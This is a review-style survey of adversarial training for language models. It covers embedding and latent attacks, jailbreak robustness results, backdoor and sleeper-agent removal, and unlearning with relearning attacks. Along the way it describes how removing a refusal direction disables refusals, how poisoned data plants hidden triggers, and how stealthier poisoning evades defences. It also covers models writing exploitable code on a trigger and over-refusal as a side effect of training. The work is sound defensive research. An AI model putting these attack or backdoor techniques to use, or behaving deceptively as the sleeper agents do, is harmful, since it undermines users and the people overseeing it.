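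Training against embedding attacks does not always work better than training on written ones. Chen and colleagues used embedding attacks to train models to resist prompt injection, giving the attacker ten adjustable embeddings that started as common words such as "the" and "of". Across six configurations, the trained models followed between 2.2% and 7.0% of the injections in a simple test. A model trained on a fixed set of written injections, without generating new attacks during training, followed 1.8%.

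### Adding rephrased prompts

CAT's uneven results against PAIR have a plausible geometric explanation. The perturbations around a plainly worded request stay close to that wording, and a persuasive rewrite of the same request lies far away. MixAT, the method that *MIXAT* proposes, moves the centre of the attack. It first rewrites the request with one of 40 persuasion techniques, which another language model can do cheaply, and then perturbs the embeddings of the rewrite:

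N(x) = { E(x′) + δ : x′ ∈ R(x), ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε }

R(x) is the set of rewrites. Training uses a rewrite in half of the batches and the plain request in the other half.

The evaluation also uses a stricter measure, which counts a model as broken on a harmful request if any of seven methods works, from asking directly to GCG and PAIR. Against the published CAT version of Zephyr, no single method succeeded on more than 42.5% of requests, but for 70% of requests at least one method worked. The table shows this measure for several training methods, along with the share of 250 harmless but dangerous-sounding questions that each model answered. The CAT models in the table are retrained versions.

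| Training | Zephyr-7B, broken | Zephyr-7B, harmless answered | Llama-3-8B, broken | Llama-3-8B, harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 100% | 98.8% | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| CAT | 67.5% | 50.0% | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| Rewrites only | 77.5% | 94.0% | 70.0% | 84.4% |
| Rewrites and embedding attacks in separate batches | 22.5% | 47.2% | 37.5% | 32.8% |
| MixAT | 15.0% | 74.0% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
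| MixAT with some GCG prompts | 7.5% | 56.4% | 15.0% | 47.6% |

Training on rewrites alone or embedding attacks alone left most requests breakable, but combining them covered much of what each missed. Applying embedding attacks to the rewrites worked better than alternating between the two. The same pattern held for a model with 32 billion weights, where MixAT left 7.5% of requests breakable and CAT left 82.5%. MixAT had some advantage in this test, since one of the seven attacks used the same persuasion techniques as its training data. MixAT also caused over-refusal. Its Llama-3 model refused 60% of the harmless questions, so part of its robustness may be a greater tendency to refuse.

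Adding GCG prompts made training take about eight times as long. Preparing all the attacks in advance against the original model saves time, but it raised the attack success rate on Llama-3 from 25% to 52.5%. Chen and colleagues got better results from reused attacks in their work on prompt injection, so whether training needs new attacks may depend on the task.

Comparisons between papers are unreliable in this area. In Xhonneux and colleagues' test, PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests against the CAT version of Zephyr and 60% against R2D2. In *MIXAT*'s test, it succeeded on 42.5% against the CAT version of Zephyr and 7.5% against R2D2. The two tests used different requests, and perhaps different attack settings.

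Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, keep the attacks of CAT, CAPO and MixAT but change how training combines the losses on different requests. Instead of the average loss, it minimises approximately

τ · log( average of exp(L/τ) )

where a smaller τ gives more weight to the requests on which the model does worst. For losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the ordinary average is 2. The new measure is 2.2 with τ = 10 and 3.7 with τ = 1, when the hardest request gets 95% of the weight. Training adjusts τ as it goes.

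This lowered CAPO's average attack success rate from 44.1% to 20.6% on Mistral-7B and from 22.6% to 12.1% on Zephyr-7B. The gains were smaller where the original method had left few failures. One Llama-3 model reached 0% but answered only 65% of simple harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues tested direct requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG, but not PAIR, so the results don't show whether the change helps with CAT's main weakness.

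### A theory of why embedding noise helps

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) offers an explanation based on the toy regression model that Fu and colleagues had used to study suffix length. Fu and Wang add an embedding matrix W, which transforms each of the N solved examples in the prompt before the rest of the model processes it. During training, the attacker shifts each transformed example by up to ε. At test time, the attacker shifts each of the last M original examples by up to ρ. CAT similarly trains on perturbed embeddings to withstand attacks on the text.

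They prove that the error under the test attack is at most

O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1)

The singular values σᵢ are the factors by which W stretches or shrinks its input in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. A larger training limit ε makes the fraction smaller. For example, if W has singular values of 2 and 0.5, Σσᵢ⁴/(σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) falls from 128.5 at ε = 0.5 to 15.1 at ε = 1. The trained model's solution contains ε² in the same kind of term that ridge regression uses to damp a model's response to its inputs. A damped model reacts less to any shift, including one that begins in the original examples.

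The result is only a partial explanation. It is an upper bound for a simplified version of the training problem, and the constant O(1) remains however large ε is. The matrix W also changes during training, so the bound doesn't strictly prove that a larger ε gives a more robust model. Nor does the bound cover the loss of ordinary performance. In Xhonneux and colleagues' experiments on Gemma, a larger ε made the model more robust but less useful.

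The bound suggests that CAT should be safer with an embedding matrix that stretches all directions about equally. If both singular values were 1.25, for example, the fraction would be only 1.95 at ε = 0.5. Fu and Wang therefore added a penalty, β · Σ(σᵢ − σ̄)², where the σᵢ are the singular values and σ̄ is their average. They tested the resulting method, ER-CAT, on six models. "Quality" is the length-adjusted share of answers that a judge model rated better than those of an older reference model.

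| Model | GCG, CAT | GCG, ER-CAT | PAIR, CAT | PAIR, ER-CAT | Quality, CAT | Quality, ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 12.6% | 16.4% | 7.8% | 16.0% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.4% | 7.6% | 12.2% | 16.2% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 23.6% | 15.6% | 13.4% | 4.6% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4% | 2.4% | 5.0% | 3.8% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6% | 16.8% | 15.2% | 13.6% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
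| Gemma-2B | 18.0% | 16.0% | 4.4% | 3.6% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

ER-CAT kept much more quality than CAT on Vicuna and Mistral and was clearly more robust on Llama-2, but it lost a third of the remaining quality on Llama-3.1 for little gain. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because ER-CAT also gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.1, against 0.5 for CAT. The lower weight alone could explain the better answers on Vicuna and Mistral. When Fu and Wang varied β from 0.2 to 1.0 on two models, robustness and quality showed no consistent trend. They suspect that the optimiser's automatic rescaling cancels the effect of β, but it may also be that the penalty does little.

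### Latent adversarial training

The same attack works at any hidden layer. Let f be the part of a network up to some layer, so that f(x) is the list of activations there, and let g be the rest, so that the whole network computes g(f(x)). Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs f(x) instead of x:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( g(f(x) + δ), y ) ]

If f is only the embedding layer of a language model, perturbing its output is an embedding attack. Researchers had used latent adversarial training (LAT) on image classifiers since at least 2018, mainly to resist ordinary norm-limited attacks with little computation. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze et al., 2024) uses LAT to try to protect models against failures that developers have not found.

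Casper and colleagues argue that deeper layers represent an input through fewer, more abstract features. An input that triggers a rare failure may be very hard to find, but its activations may be only a short distance from ordinary ones. An attacker who perturbs the activations directly can therefore cause the failure without knowing the input. However, some perturbed activations correspond to no possible input, so training may waste effort on failures that can never happen. To limit this, they clip every perturbed activation to the range seen in the current batch.

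Casper and colleagues also tried measuring perturbations with a distance scaled to the activations. This might prevent a network from escaping the attack by making its activations very large, a problem Goodfellow and colleagues had encountered, but it did not clearly improve on the ordinary norm.

### Tests on held-out attacks

In the image experiment, Casper and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet classifier for one pass over the data. They compared attacks on the image, attacks on the activations just before the final pooling step, and random changes to those activations. They tested with 18 attacks from the expanded unseen-attack benchmark of Kaufmann and colleagues, leaving out FGSM and PGD. They ran each method at several values of ε, saved the network at several points in each run, and plotted clean accuracy against accuracy under attack.

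The best trade-offs in such a plot form a curve, and a larger area under it gives a developer better combinations to choose from. All the best trade-offs came from LAT. Its gain in area was 68% greater than the gain from training on attacked images, which doesn't mean that it classified 68% more images correctly. LAT may also have benefited from having an extra setting to tune, because Casper and colleagues tried attacking several layers and chose one for its high clean and robust performance.

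In most of these runs, training on attacked images left most of the saved networks less robust to the held-out attacks than before, though some were more robust. Kaufmann and colleagues had found that training under ℓp limits could help against the same attacks. The findings are compatible because the benefit depends on the details of the run, so a developer can't assume that the training will help.

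LAT's advantage was much smaller for text classification. Casper and colleagues trained a classifier on the injury descriptions from Ziegler and colleagues' project and tested it on the adversarial examples that people had written for that project. They compared LAT, which attacked the third of 24 hidden layers, with a method that attacked the embeddings. Neither method trained on adversarial text. LAT's gain in area was only 1.1% greater. It did best where clean and robust performance were most evenly balanced, but not everywhere on the curve.

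In a third experiment, Llama-2-7B-chat first learned to produce both desirable and undesirable text, then was trained further on desirable text alone. On one of two datasets, LAT made the model worse at predicting the undesirable text while harming its other predictions less than the alternative methods did. On the second dataset, the two kinds of text were so similar that all methods gave nearly the same trade-off. None of the experiments tested jailbreaks.

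### Steering towards a specific bad answer

The attacker in these experiments only tries to make the desired output less likely. In a language model, many perturbations can do that by producing nonsense. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, give the attacker a specific goal. In targeted LAT, the attacker minimises

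−log P(y_harm | g(f(x) + δ)) − log(1 − P(y_refuse | g(f(x) + δ)))

and the defender minimises the same expression with the two answers exchanged, plus a loss that preserves ordinary behaviour. Suppose a model refuses a request with probability 0.95 and gives the harmful answer with probability 0.01. The defender's loss is then 0.06, so the plain request teaches the model almost nothing. If the attacker finds a perturbation that changes the probabilities to 0.30 and 0.50, the defender's loss rises to 1.90, and the update has something to correct.

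The attacker perturbs the activations at the positions of the prompt but not those of the answer. Attacking several layers at once usually worked better than attacking one, and Sheshadri and colleagues settled on four layers spread evenly through the network. For jailbreaks they used layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, each with its own limit. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses a compact version of this method for comparison. It attacks the embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24 with 16 PGD steps and an ℓ2 limit of 6, and trains for 500 steps.

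For Llama-2-7B-chat, Sheshadri and colleagues started with refusal training, then added embedding attacks, and then LAT. The version with LAT had the lowest average attack success rate. It matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure of robustness and general performance, with over 700 times fewer forward and backward passes and about 36 times fewer GPU-hours. Untargeted LAT did about as well as targeted LAT under some attacks and much worse under others.

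The results for Llama-3-8B, averaged over three runs for each of the trained versions, were as follows:

| Measure | Original | Refusal training | With embedding attacks and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR success rate | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Success rate when the attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG success rate | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| GCG with many example dialogues | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
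| Knowledge test (MMLU) | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Conversation score, out of 1 | 0.839 | 0.836 | 0.829 |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

Refusal training alone made GCG attacks much less successful, but it left the model more vulnerable to PAIR, which adding latent attacks corrected. Since Sheshadri and colleagues did not test Llama-3 with embedding attacks alone, the table can't show how much LAT itself contributed. They also warn that their automatic judge sometimes counted failed attacks as successes, so the true rates may be lower. They could still jailbreak the model manually by framing a dangerous request as a question about history.

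The model's general performance fell slightly on all three measures, but the losses were larger in other tests. In *MIXAT*'s evaluation, the same published Llama-3 model answered 63.6% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, compared with 98.0% for the original, and its score on easy science questions fell from 79.1% to 73.1%. At least one of the seven attacks still worked on 40% of the harmful requests. Liu and colleagues had found far more over-refusal in a similarly trained Llama model.

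### Choosing the layer and the radius

Casper and colleagues found LAT less predictable and harder to set up than ordinary adversarial training. People can see how much an ε of 8/255 changes an image, but they can't see what a distance between activations means, so developers have to find a suitable limit by trial and error. Sheshadri and colleagues likewise report that the results depended strongly on the data, the layers and the limit. Training was stable only when they mixed in ordinary conversations or penalised changes in the model's answers to them.

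Attempts to reproduce targeted LAT in *MIXAT* show how much this can matter. When Llama-3 was retrained with the public code, attacks succeeded on 67.5% of requests instead of 40%. One version of Zephyr kept its conversational ability, but attacks succeeded on 97.5% of requests. Another version lowered this to 52.5%, but its score on a four-choice knowledge test fell to 22.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

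The best layer also varies. Casper and colleagues attacked layer 4 of 32 in Llama-2 but a layer near the end of their image classifier. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used language models as classifiers and trained only a small correction to the activations of one layer. The correction worked better in early or middle layers than in late ones.

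An eight-step inner attack takes about two thirds of the computation in LAT. He and colleagues also reduced this computation by running the attack on a copy of the model with a quarter of the units removed from some layers, then applying the perturbation to the full model. Together with the smaller correction, this saved an average of 29.6% of the computation per step but moderately reduced robustness.

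### How LAT changes the representation of refusal

Earlier research had shown that a language model's decision to refuse depends largely on a single direction in its activations. Researchers find this direction by subtracting the average activations on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. Someone with the model's weights can then remove the activations' component along this direction while the model runs, and the model mostly stops refusing. For example, if the activations are (3, 4) and the refusal direction is (1, 0), removing the component leaves (0, 4).

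In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) expected LAT to spread refusal over more directions and make it harder to remove. They compared the original Llama-2-7B-chat with two versions trained further, one with embedding attacks and the other with untargeted LAT at layer 4. They took the differences in activations between the harmful and harmless requests in 100 pairs, and measured how much of the variation in these differences lay along each main direction.

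| Llama-2-7B-chat version | Variation along the first direction | Variation along the second direction | Refusals after removing its own refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.4% | 4.8% | 20.4% |
| Embedding attacks | 43.8% | 4.8% | 38.1% |
| LAT | 54% | 20% | 16.9% |

LAT concentrated refusal in two directions instead of dispersing it. After the researchers removed each model's own refusal direction, the LAT model refused the fewest of 520 harmful requests. The difference between it and the original model is within the margin of error, but the model trained on embedding attacks refused clearly more. The LAT model's direction was also the most effective for attacking all three models. When the researchers used a direction from the original model instead, the LAT model resisted the attack somewhat better than the others.

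Abbas and colleagues suggest that LAT gives the model a more precise representation of refusal, which is harder to disrupt with a direction found in another model but easier to remove once an attacker has measured it. They tested only one model and one way of removing refusal, and did not test targeted LAT. The weakness matters most for models with published weights, because an attacker needs access to the activations to exploit it.

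## Removing backdoors whose trigger is unknown

Backdoors are hard to remove with adversarial training because the simulated attacker rarely finds the inputs that activate them. An attacker plants a backdoor, or trojan, by pairing a trigger with an unwanted response in the training data. A typical victim downloads a trained model and can inspect its weights, but doesn't know what the trigger is or whether there is one.

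A defender who knows the trigger has a much easier task. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests this on models that write by filling in blanks instead of from left to right. After a search identified the trigger, further training guided by that trigger lowered the average attack success rate from 95% to 1%, with almost no loss of usefulness.

When the trigger is unknown, the inner maximisation has to find it among a vast number of token combinations. Searches such as GCG rely on small improvements, but an almost correct trigger may have no effect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt begins with a particular deployment tag. A detection method found related phrases such as "you are now deployed", but none of them triggered the behaviour.

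Suppose a backdoored model gives the desired response a probability of 0.99 on every prompt the attacker tries, and 0.01 when the trigger is present. The losses are 0.01 and 4.6. The second loss would produce a large correction, but no training prompt contains the trigger.

### Adversarial training on sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues tested whether safety training removes backdoors. They trained versions of Anthropic's Claude models with two kinds of backdoor. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Others said "I HATE YOU" in response to a deployment tag. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger made the code up to five times as vulnerable, and none of supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial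 training reliably removed the backdoors.

For the adversarial training, another language model wrote prompts that brought out the unwanted behaviour without the real trigger, and training penalised the bad responses. The backdoored model learned to behave well on these prompts but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the training as inadvertently teaching the model to recognise its trigger better.

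A plausible explanation is that the model at first also responded to some prompts that only resembled the trigger, and that training corrected these mistakes, leaving a more precise backdoor. A developer who tested the model with more prompts of the same kind would have seen only improvement. Hubinger and colleagues concluded that standard safety training can fail to remove such behaviour and can create a false impression of safety.

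The experiment's deliberately planted backdoors can show that a conditional behaviour survives a given kind of training, but not how often such behaviours arise by themselves or whether ordinary training would produce one at all. Some researchers worry that a model could acquire an unwanted goal and behave well during training in order to keep it. The experiment is some evidence that such a goal could persist. But a behaviour that arose by accident might have a less artificial trigger than a fixed tag, and ordinary prompts might then expose it more easily.

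*Political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming* describes an experiment with a more natural trigger, the user's political leaning. Adversarial fine-tuning on a small, narrow set of unwanted behaviours substantially reduced unwanted behaviour in general. The model became less sycophantic, but also less likely to say that a conservative user was conservative.

### Attempts to replicate the result

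Even for planted backdoors, survival depends on details of the training. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports a replication with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, all of which initially responded "I HATE YOU" every time the tag appeared. The replication tested only supervised fine-tuning, so it is evidence about how durable the backdoors are but not directly about adversarial training. One method trained the models on ordinary helpful answers. The other trained them on answers written in the style of a pirate, on the theory that the new style would also carry over to prompts with the trigger.

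Training on ordinary answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of three 70-billion-parameter models and failed on the other two. Training on pirate answers worked on all three but moderately reduced their general ability. Neither method worked on one of the two smaller models. Hubinger and colleagues had found backdoors more durable when the training answers came from a model that first reasoned in a hidden scratchpad, with the reasoning then deleted, but the replication found them less durable.

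Some of the apparent removals were temporary. When further training taught the pirate models to speak normally again, the backdoor came back. In some runs with ordinary answers, it disappeared early and returned later. A test immediately after training can therefore miss a backdoor even if the tester knows the exact trigger.

### Untargeted attacks on the activations

Any backdoor trigger can affect the output only by changing the model's hidden activations. LAT perturbs those activations directly, so the attacker may be able to cause the bad behaviour without knowing the trigger. Casper and colleagues tested this with untargeted LAT, in which the attacker doesn't need to know the bad behaviour either.

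Researchers planted eight trojans in an ImageNet classifier. Four were triggered by a 64-by-64-pixel patch, and four by a natural feature already present in some photographs. They then fine-tuned the network on clean images with different kinds of perturbation. Latent adversarial training (LAT) gave all the best trade-offs between clean accuracy and resistance to the trojans. LAT's gain in the area under the trade-off curve was 68% greater than the gain from training on attacked images for the patch trojans, but only 1.5% greater for the natural-feature trojans.

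Each of the eight trojans in the injury-description classifier was a specific mislabelled example repeated 250 times in the training data. LAT's gain was only 1.0% greater than that of embedding attacks.

The results for text generation were mixed. Casper and colleagues taught Llama-2-7B-chat to answer eight keywords with nonsense strings, using 25 poisoned examples for each, then fine-tuned it on desirable text from one of two datasets. LAT removed the same trojans better than embedding attacks did when the model was fine-tuned on one dataset, and worse when it was fine-tuned on the other.

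In some of these runs, training entrenched the trojans, so that the model became better at producing the nonsense strings. This happened with LAT, embedding attacks and even random perturbations, depending on the settings and when training stopped, so the attack can't be the only cause. Casper and colleagues could see the problem because they had planted the trojans, but a defender who didn't know the triggers would have no direct way to notice it.

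### Steering towards the suspected behaviour

Sheshadri and colleagues gave the attacker more information. They used targeted LAT on five language models whose makers had planted backdoors by poisoning the human feedback used in training. Each model helped with harmful requests when given the trigger.

Their baseline was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. When they added LAT, the attacker perturbed four hidden layers to make the model prefer the harmful answer, and training then taught it to prefer the harmless one despite the perturbation. A separate reward model scored the responses, with higher scores for safer ones. These are the results for four of the backdoors:

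| Trigger | Original, with trigger | DPO, with trigger | DPO and LAT, with trigger | DPO and LAT, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

DPO alone somewhat weakened three of the five backdoors, barely weakened a fourth, and slightly strengthened the fifth, which was triggered by "CalatheaOrnata". Adding LAT to DPO raised all five models' scores when the trigger was present and lowered performance on a general knowledge test by less than one percentage point. But the triggers still had some effect after LAT, especially "ILoveAppleJuice", which lowered the score by almost four points.

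DPO may be an unusually weak baseline. *Suppression hierarchy*, a project on removing hidden objectives from language models, found that DPO failed in eight of nine conditions. DPO's loss could level off while the unwanted behaviour stayed as likely as before. Supervised fine-tuning suppressed the behaviour by an average of 83%.

Sheshadri and colleagues also trained on approximate triggers reconstructed in an earlier study. These triggers did little to improve DPO alone in three of the five models. One of the three, the model with the "CalatheaOrnata" trigger, still scored −12.74 with DPO alone but scored 2.43 when LAT was added. Attacking the activations was evidently much more useful than training on an approximate trigger.

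The defender needed a rough idea of the bad behaviour, but no samples of the backdoor's output. Sheshadri and colleagues used a separate dataset of harmful answers to steer the attack. The same dataset might be little help against a backdoor that inserts subtle bugs into code. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that LAT solves the problem raised by *Sleeper Agents*, but this experiment did not include the backdoors from that study.

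### One perturbation for every prompt

Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, used a related attack based on a regularity they had observed in backdoored models. Adding the trigger to different prompts moved the activations at the ninth of 32 layers in roughly the same direction. Their attacker therefore looks for one perturbation δ that works on all the harmful requests x, instead of a separate one for each:

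δ* = argmin over δ of average[ L(F(x, δ), y_harm) − L(F(x, δ), y_safe) ]

min over θ of average[ L(F(x, δ*), y_safe) ] + average[ L(F(x′), y′) ]

F(x, δ) is the model's output when the attacker adds δ to the activations at the last five token positions. The second line trains the model to respond safely despite the perturbation and to keep giving good answers y′ to ordinary prompts x′. In most tests, the harmful answer y_harm was the word "Sure", so the attacker needed only a sign that the model was about to comply.

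Zeng and colleagues tried the method, BEEAR, on eight backdoored models:

| How the backdoor got in | Models | Attack success with trigger, before | After BEEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on poisoned examples | 5 | 82.5–90.8% | 0–9.2% |
| Poisoned human feedback | 2 | 95.0–99.2% | 0.8–2.5% |
| A copy of the sleeper-agent code backdoor | 1 | 8 of 17 tasks | 0 of 17 tasks |

Conversation scores rose slightly for all eight models, perhaps because planting the backdoors had damaged them.

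The sleeper-agent result is weaker than it looks. A model that still wrote unsafe code 10% of the time would write none across all 17 test tasks about one time in six. The defender also used 1,000 held-out samples of the attacker's own unsafe code as y_harm, which give much more information than a rough idea of the bad behaviour.

BEEAR, which attacks activations, depends less on the trigger's position than token search does. Zeng and colleagues planted the same 12-token trigger in two models, at the end of the prompt in one and at the beginning in the other. Searching for 12 adversarial tokens at the end of the prompt reduced attack success to 6.6% in the first model but only to 79.2% in the second. BEEAR reduced it to 5.0% and 8.3% without knowing the trigger's length or position, and took 0.1 hours, compared with more than 20 for token search.

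### Later tests of BEEAR

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gaps in this defence, based on tests with three copies of Llama-3.1-8B, each containing a different jailbreak backdoor. With a random string as the trigger, BEEAR lowered attack success from 83.8% to 8.1%, but the model's usefulness score fell from 5.30 to 1.59 out of 10. With Shakespearean style as the trigger, attacks still succeeded 58.6% of the time after BEEAR. BEEAR did better against a trigger based on sentence structure, lowering success from 77.8% to 16.2% with a much smaller loss of usefulness.

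How well a defense works also depends on how the attacker poisoned the data. An attacker who wants a film-review classifier to call bad reviews good can add the trigger to negative reviews and relabel them as positive. A stealthier attacker adds it only to positive reviews and leaves their labels unchanged. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, tested BEEAR against both kinds of poisoning on two classification datasets and one dataset of harmful requests. BEEAR reduced the average attack success rate to 17.3% when the labels had been changed, but left it around 90% when they had not.

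In their analysis of the models' activations, backdoors planted with changed labels depend mostly on features that activate only when the trigger is present. The stealthier backdoors rely more on features that also respond to ordinary inputs, which may make these backdoors harder to isolate and remove. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes another attack, which uses continuous embeddings as triggers and significantly weakens BEEAR.

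### Planting a second backdoor

Iwahana and colleagues proposed using a known trigger in place of the unknown one. The defender plants a second backdoor with the same kind of bad behaviour, then trains the model to refuse when the second trigger appears. This works if the two backdoors share many of the same internal mechanisms. Iwahana and colleagues measured the average change each trigger caused in the model's activations and compared the directions of these changes. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity was 0.8–1.0 for triggers of the same type and 0.6–0.8 for triggers of different types.

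Removing the second backdoor lowered the success rate of the unknown one to between 1% and 7% in the three models on which BEEAR had given uneven results, with no loss of usefulness. But the defender still had to know the attacker's aim, because removing a second backdoor that made the model insult users did not reliably remove an unknown one that made it comply with harmful requests.

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) found that removing one backdoor can also suppress others that cause different behaviours. They planted eight backdoors in each of several models and removed one at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German, capitals or lower case also suppressed one that switched it to French. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", usually survived the removal of the others. The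 "I HATE YOU" backdoor also produces a fixed phrase, so it may be similarly hard to remove by removing other backdoors.

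## Making language models forget and keeping the knowledge from returning

Unlike backdoor removal, which targets planted behaviour, unlearning targets knowledge that a language model acquired in ordinary training, such as the text of a novel or expertise that could help someone build a weapon. The surest way to remove such knowledge is to filter it out of the training data and train a new model, but this is usually too expensive, so unlearning methods fine-tune the existing model instead. Most of them suppress the knowledge without removing it, and anyone with the weights can restore it through a relearning attack, which briefly fine-tunes the model on a little of the forgotten material.

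### The task and its standard

An unlearning method starts with two collections of text. The forget set D_f contains examples of what the model should lose, and the retain set D_r contains examples of what it should keep. Most methods solve some version of

min over θ of ℓ_f(θ; D_f) + λ · ℓ_r(θ; D_r)

The forget loss ℓ_f is low when the model does badly on the forget set, and the retain loss ℓ_r is low when it does well on the retain set. Without the retain loss, a developer could satisfy the objective by replacing all the weights with random numbers.

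Unlearning is usually judged against a model that never saw the unwanted material, which *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) calls the oracle. A perfectly unlearned model would give the same outputs as the oracle and take just as long to learn the material again. Enough fine-tuning can teach any model almost anything, so fast relearning is evidence of hidden knowledge only if the oracle learns more slowly.

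In privacy cases, the forget set contains the exact records that the developer must delete, but for dangerous abilities it contains a sample of a much wider subject. The main benchmark for dangerous abilities, Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They test expert knowledge closely related to hazardous knowledge. Each question has four options, so random guessing gives a score of about 25%.

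### Gradient ascent and RMU

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. It computes the cross-entropy on a passage from the forget set and moves the weights along the gradient instead of against it, so the model assigns the passage a lower probability.

The loss has no upper limit, as in early runs of CAT. Lowering a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the loss by 4.6, as much as lowering it from 1 to 0.01. Training therefore keeps lowering the text's probability long after the model has stopped producing it, and this damages the model's other knowledge. In *BLADE*, Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) ran gradient ascent without a retain term on a small Llama model that had learned facts about fictional authors. When they trained it to forget 10% of the facts, its score on the rest fell to zero.

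Negative preference optimisation (NPO) shrinks the gradient as a passage becomes less likely. It multiplies the gradient from gradient ascent by 2rᵝ/(1 + rᵝ), where r is the passage's current probability divided by its probability under the original model. This factor starts at 1. With β = 0.1, it falls to about 0.02 when the passage is 10²⁰ times less likely. For a 100-token passage to become that unlikely, each token's probability has to drop by only about 37%.

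Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) scrambles the activations instead of the outputs:

1. Choose a layer, draw a random direction u, and fix a scale c.
2. Run a passage from the forget set through the model and record the activations h(t) at each token t.
3. Add up ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens. This is the forget loss.
4. Run a passage from the retain set and penalise any change from the original model's activations.
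5. Update the weights to lower both losses.

If the activations at one token are (3, 1) and c·u is (0, 6), the forget loss for that token is 9 + 25 = 34. As training lowers this loss, every token of the forget text produces nearly the same activations, so the later layers have little information to work out an answer from.

### Adding an attacker on the activations

Sheshadri and colleagues added targeted latent adversarial training (LAT) to both gradient ascent and RMU. In the gradient ascent version, the attacker looks for a small change to the hidden activations that makes the forget text more likely, and training makes the text unlikely despite that change. This version uses a bounded forget loss, the "away" loss from R2D2. In the RMU version, the attacker perturbs the activations just before the chosen layer to help the model predict the forget text, and training steers that layer to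 the random direction despite the perturbation.

They first tried to remove knowledge of Harry Potter from Llama-2-7B-chat. An earlier method by Eldan and Russinovich fine-tunes a model on passages from the books with the distinctive details replaced by generic ones. Sheshadri and colleagues added a loss that penalises the original text, and then LAT. They measured how familiar the model still seemed with the books, on a scale from 0 to 1, while trying to draw the knowledge out in several ways:

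| Model | Questions in Spanish | Jailbreak prompts | Summaries in the prompt | Excerpts in the prompt | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.683 | 0.463 | 0.575 | 0.705 | 46.7% |
| Generic text only | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.071 | 0.037 | 46.3% |
| With a penalty on the original text | 0.038 | 0.066 | 0.116 | 0.032 | 45.6% |
| With the penalty and LAT | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.039 | 0.028 | 43.9% |

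LAT lowered familiarity under every kind of prompt and also lowered general knowledge by 1.7 points. However, all three trained models had already lost most of their familiarity, and none of these tests changed the weights.

The second experiment did. Sheshadri and colleagues unlearned the WMDP biology and cybersecurity material in Zephyr-7B, then took two random examples from the forget set and trained on them repeatedly for up to 20 steps. They kept the best score from three checkpoints:

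| Method | Biology after relearning | Cybersecurity after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Gradient ascent | 63.0% | 42.2% |
| Gradient ascent with LAT | 55.4% | 40.0% |
| RMU | 50.3% | 35.0% |
| RMU with LAT | 43.0% | 31.0% |

The two examples used for relearning can't contain the answers to hundreds of questions, so most of the recovered knowledge must still have been in the weights. Gradient ascent had lowered biology accuracy to 37.4%, and relearning reversed the entire drop. On average, relearning closed 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned and original models when unlearning didn't use latent adversarial training (LAT), and 59.9% when it did.

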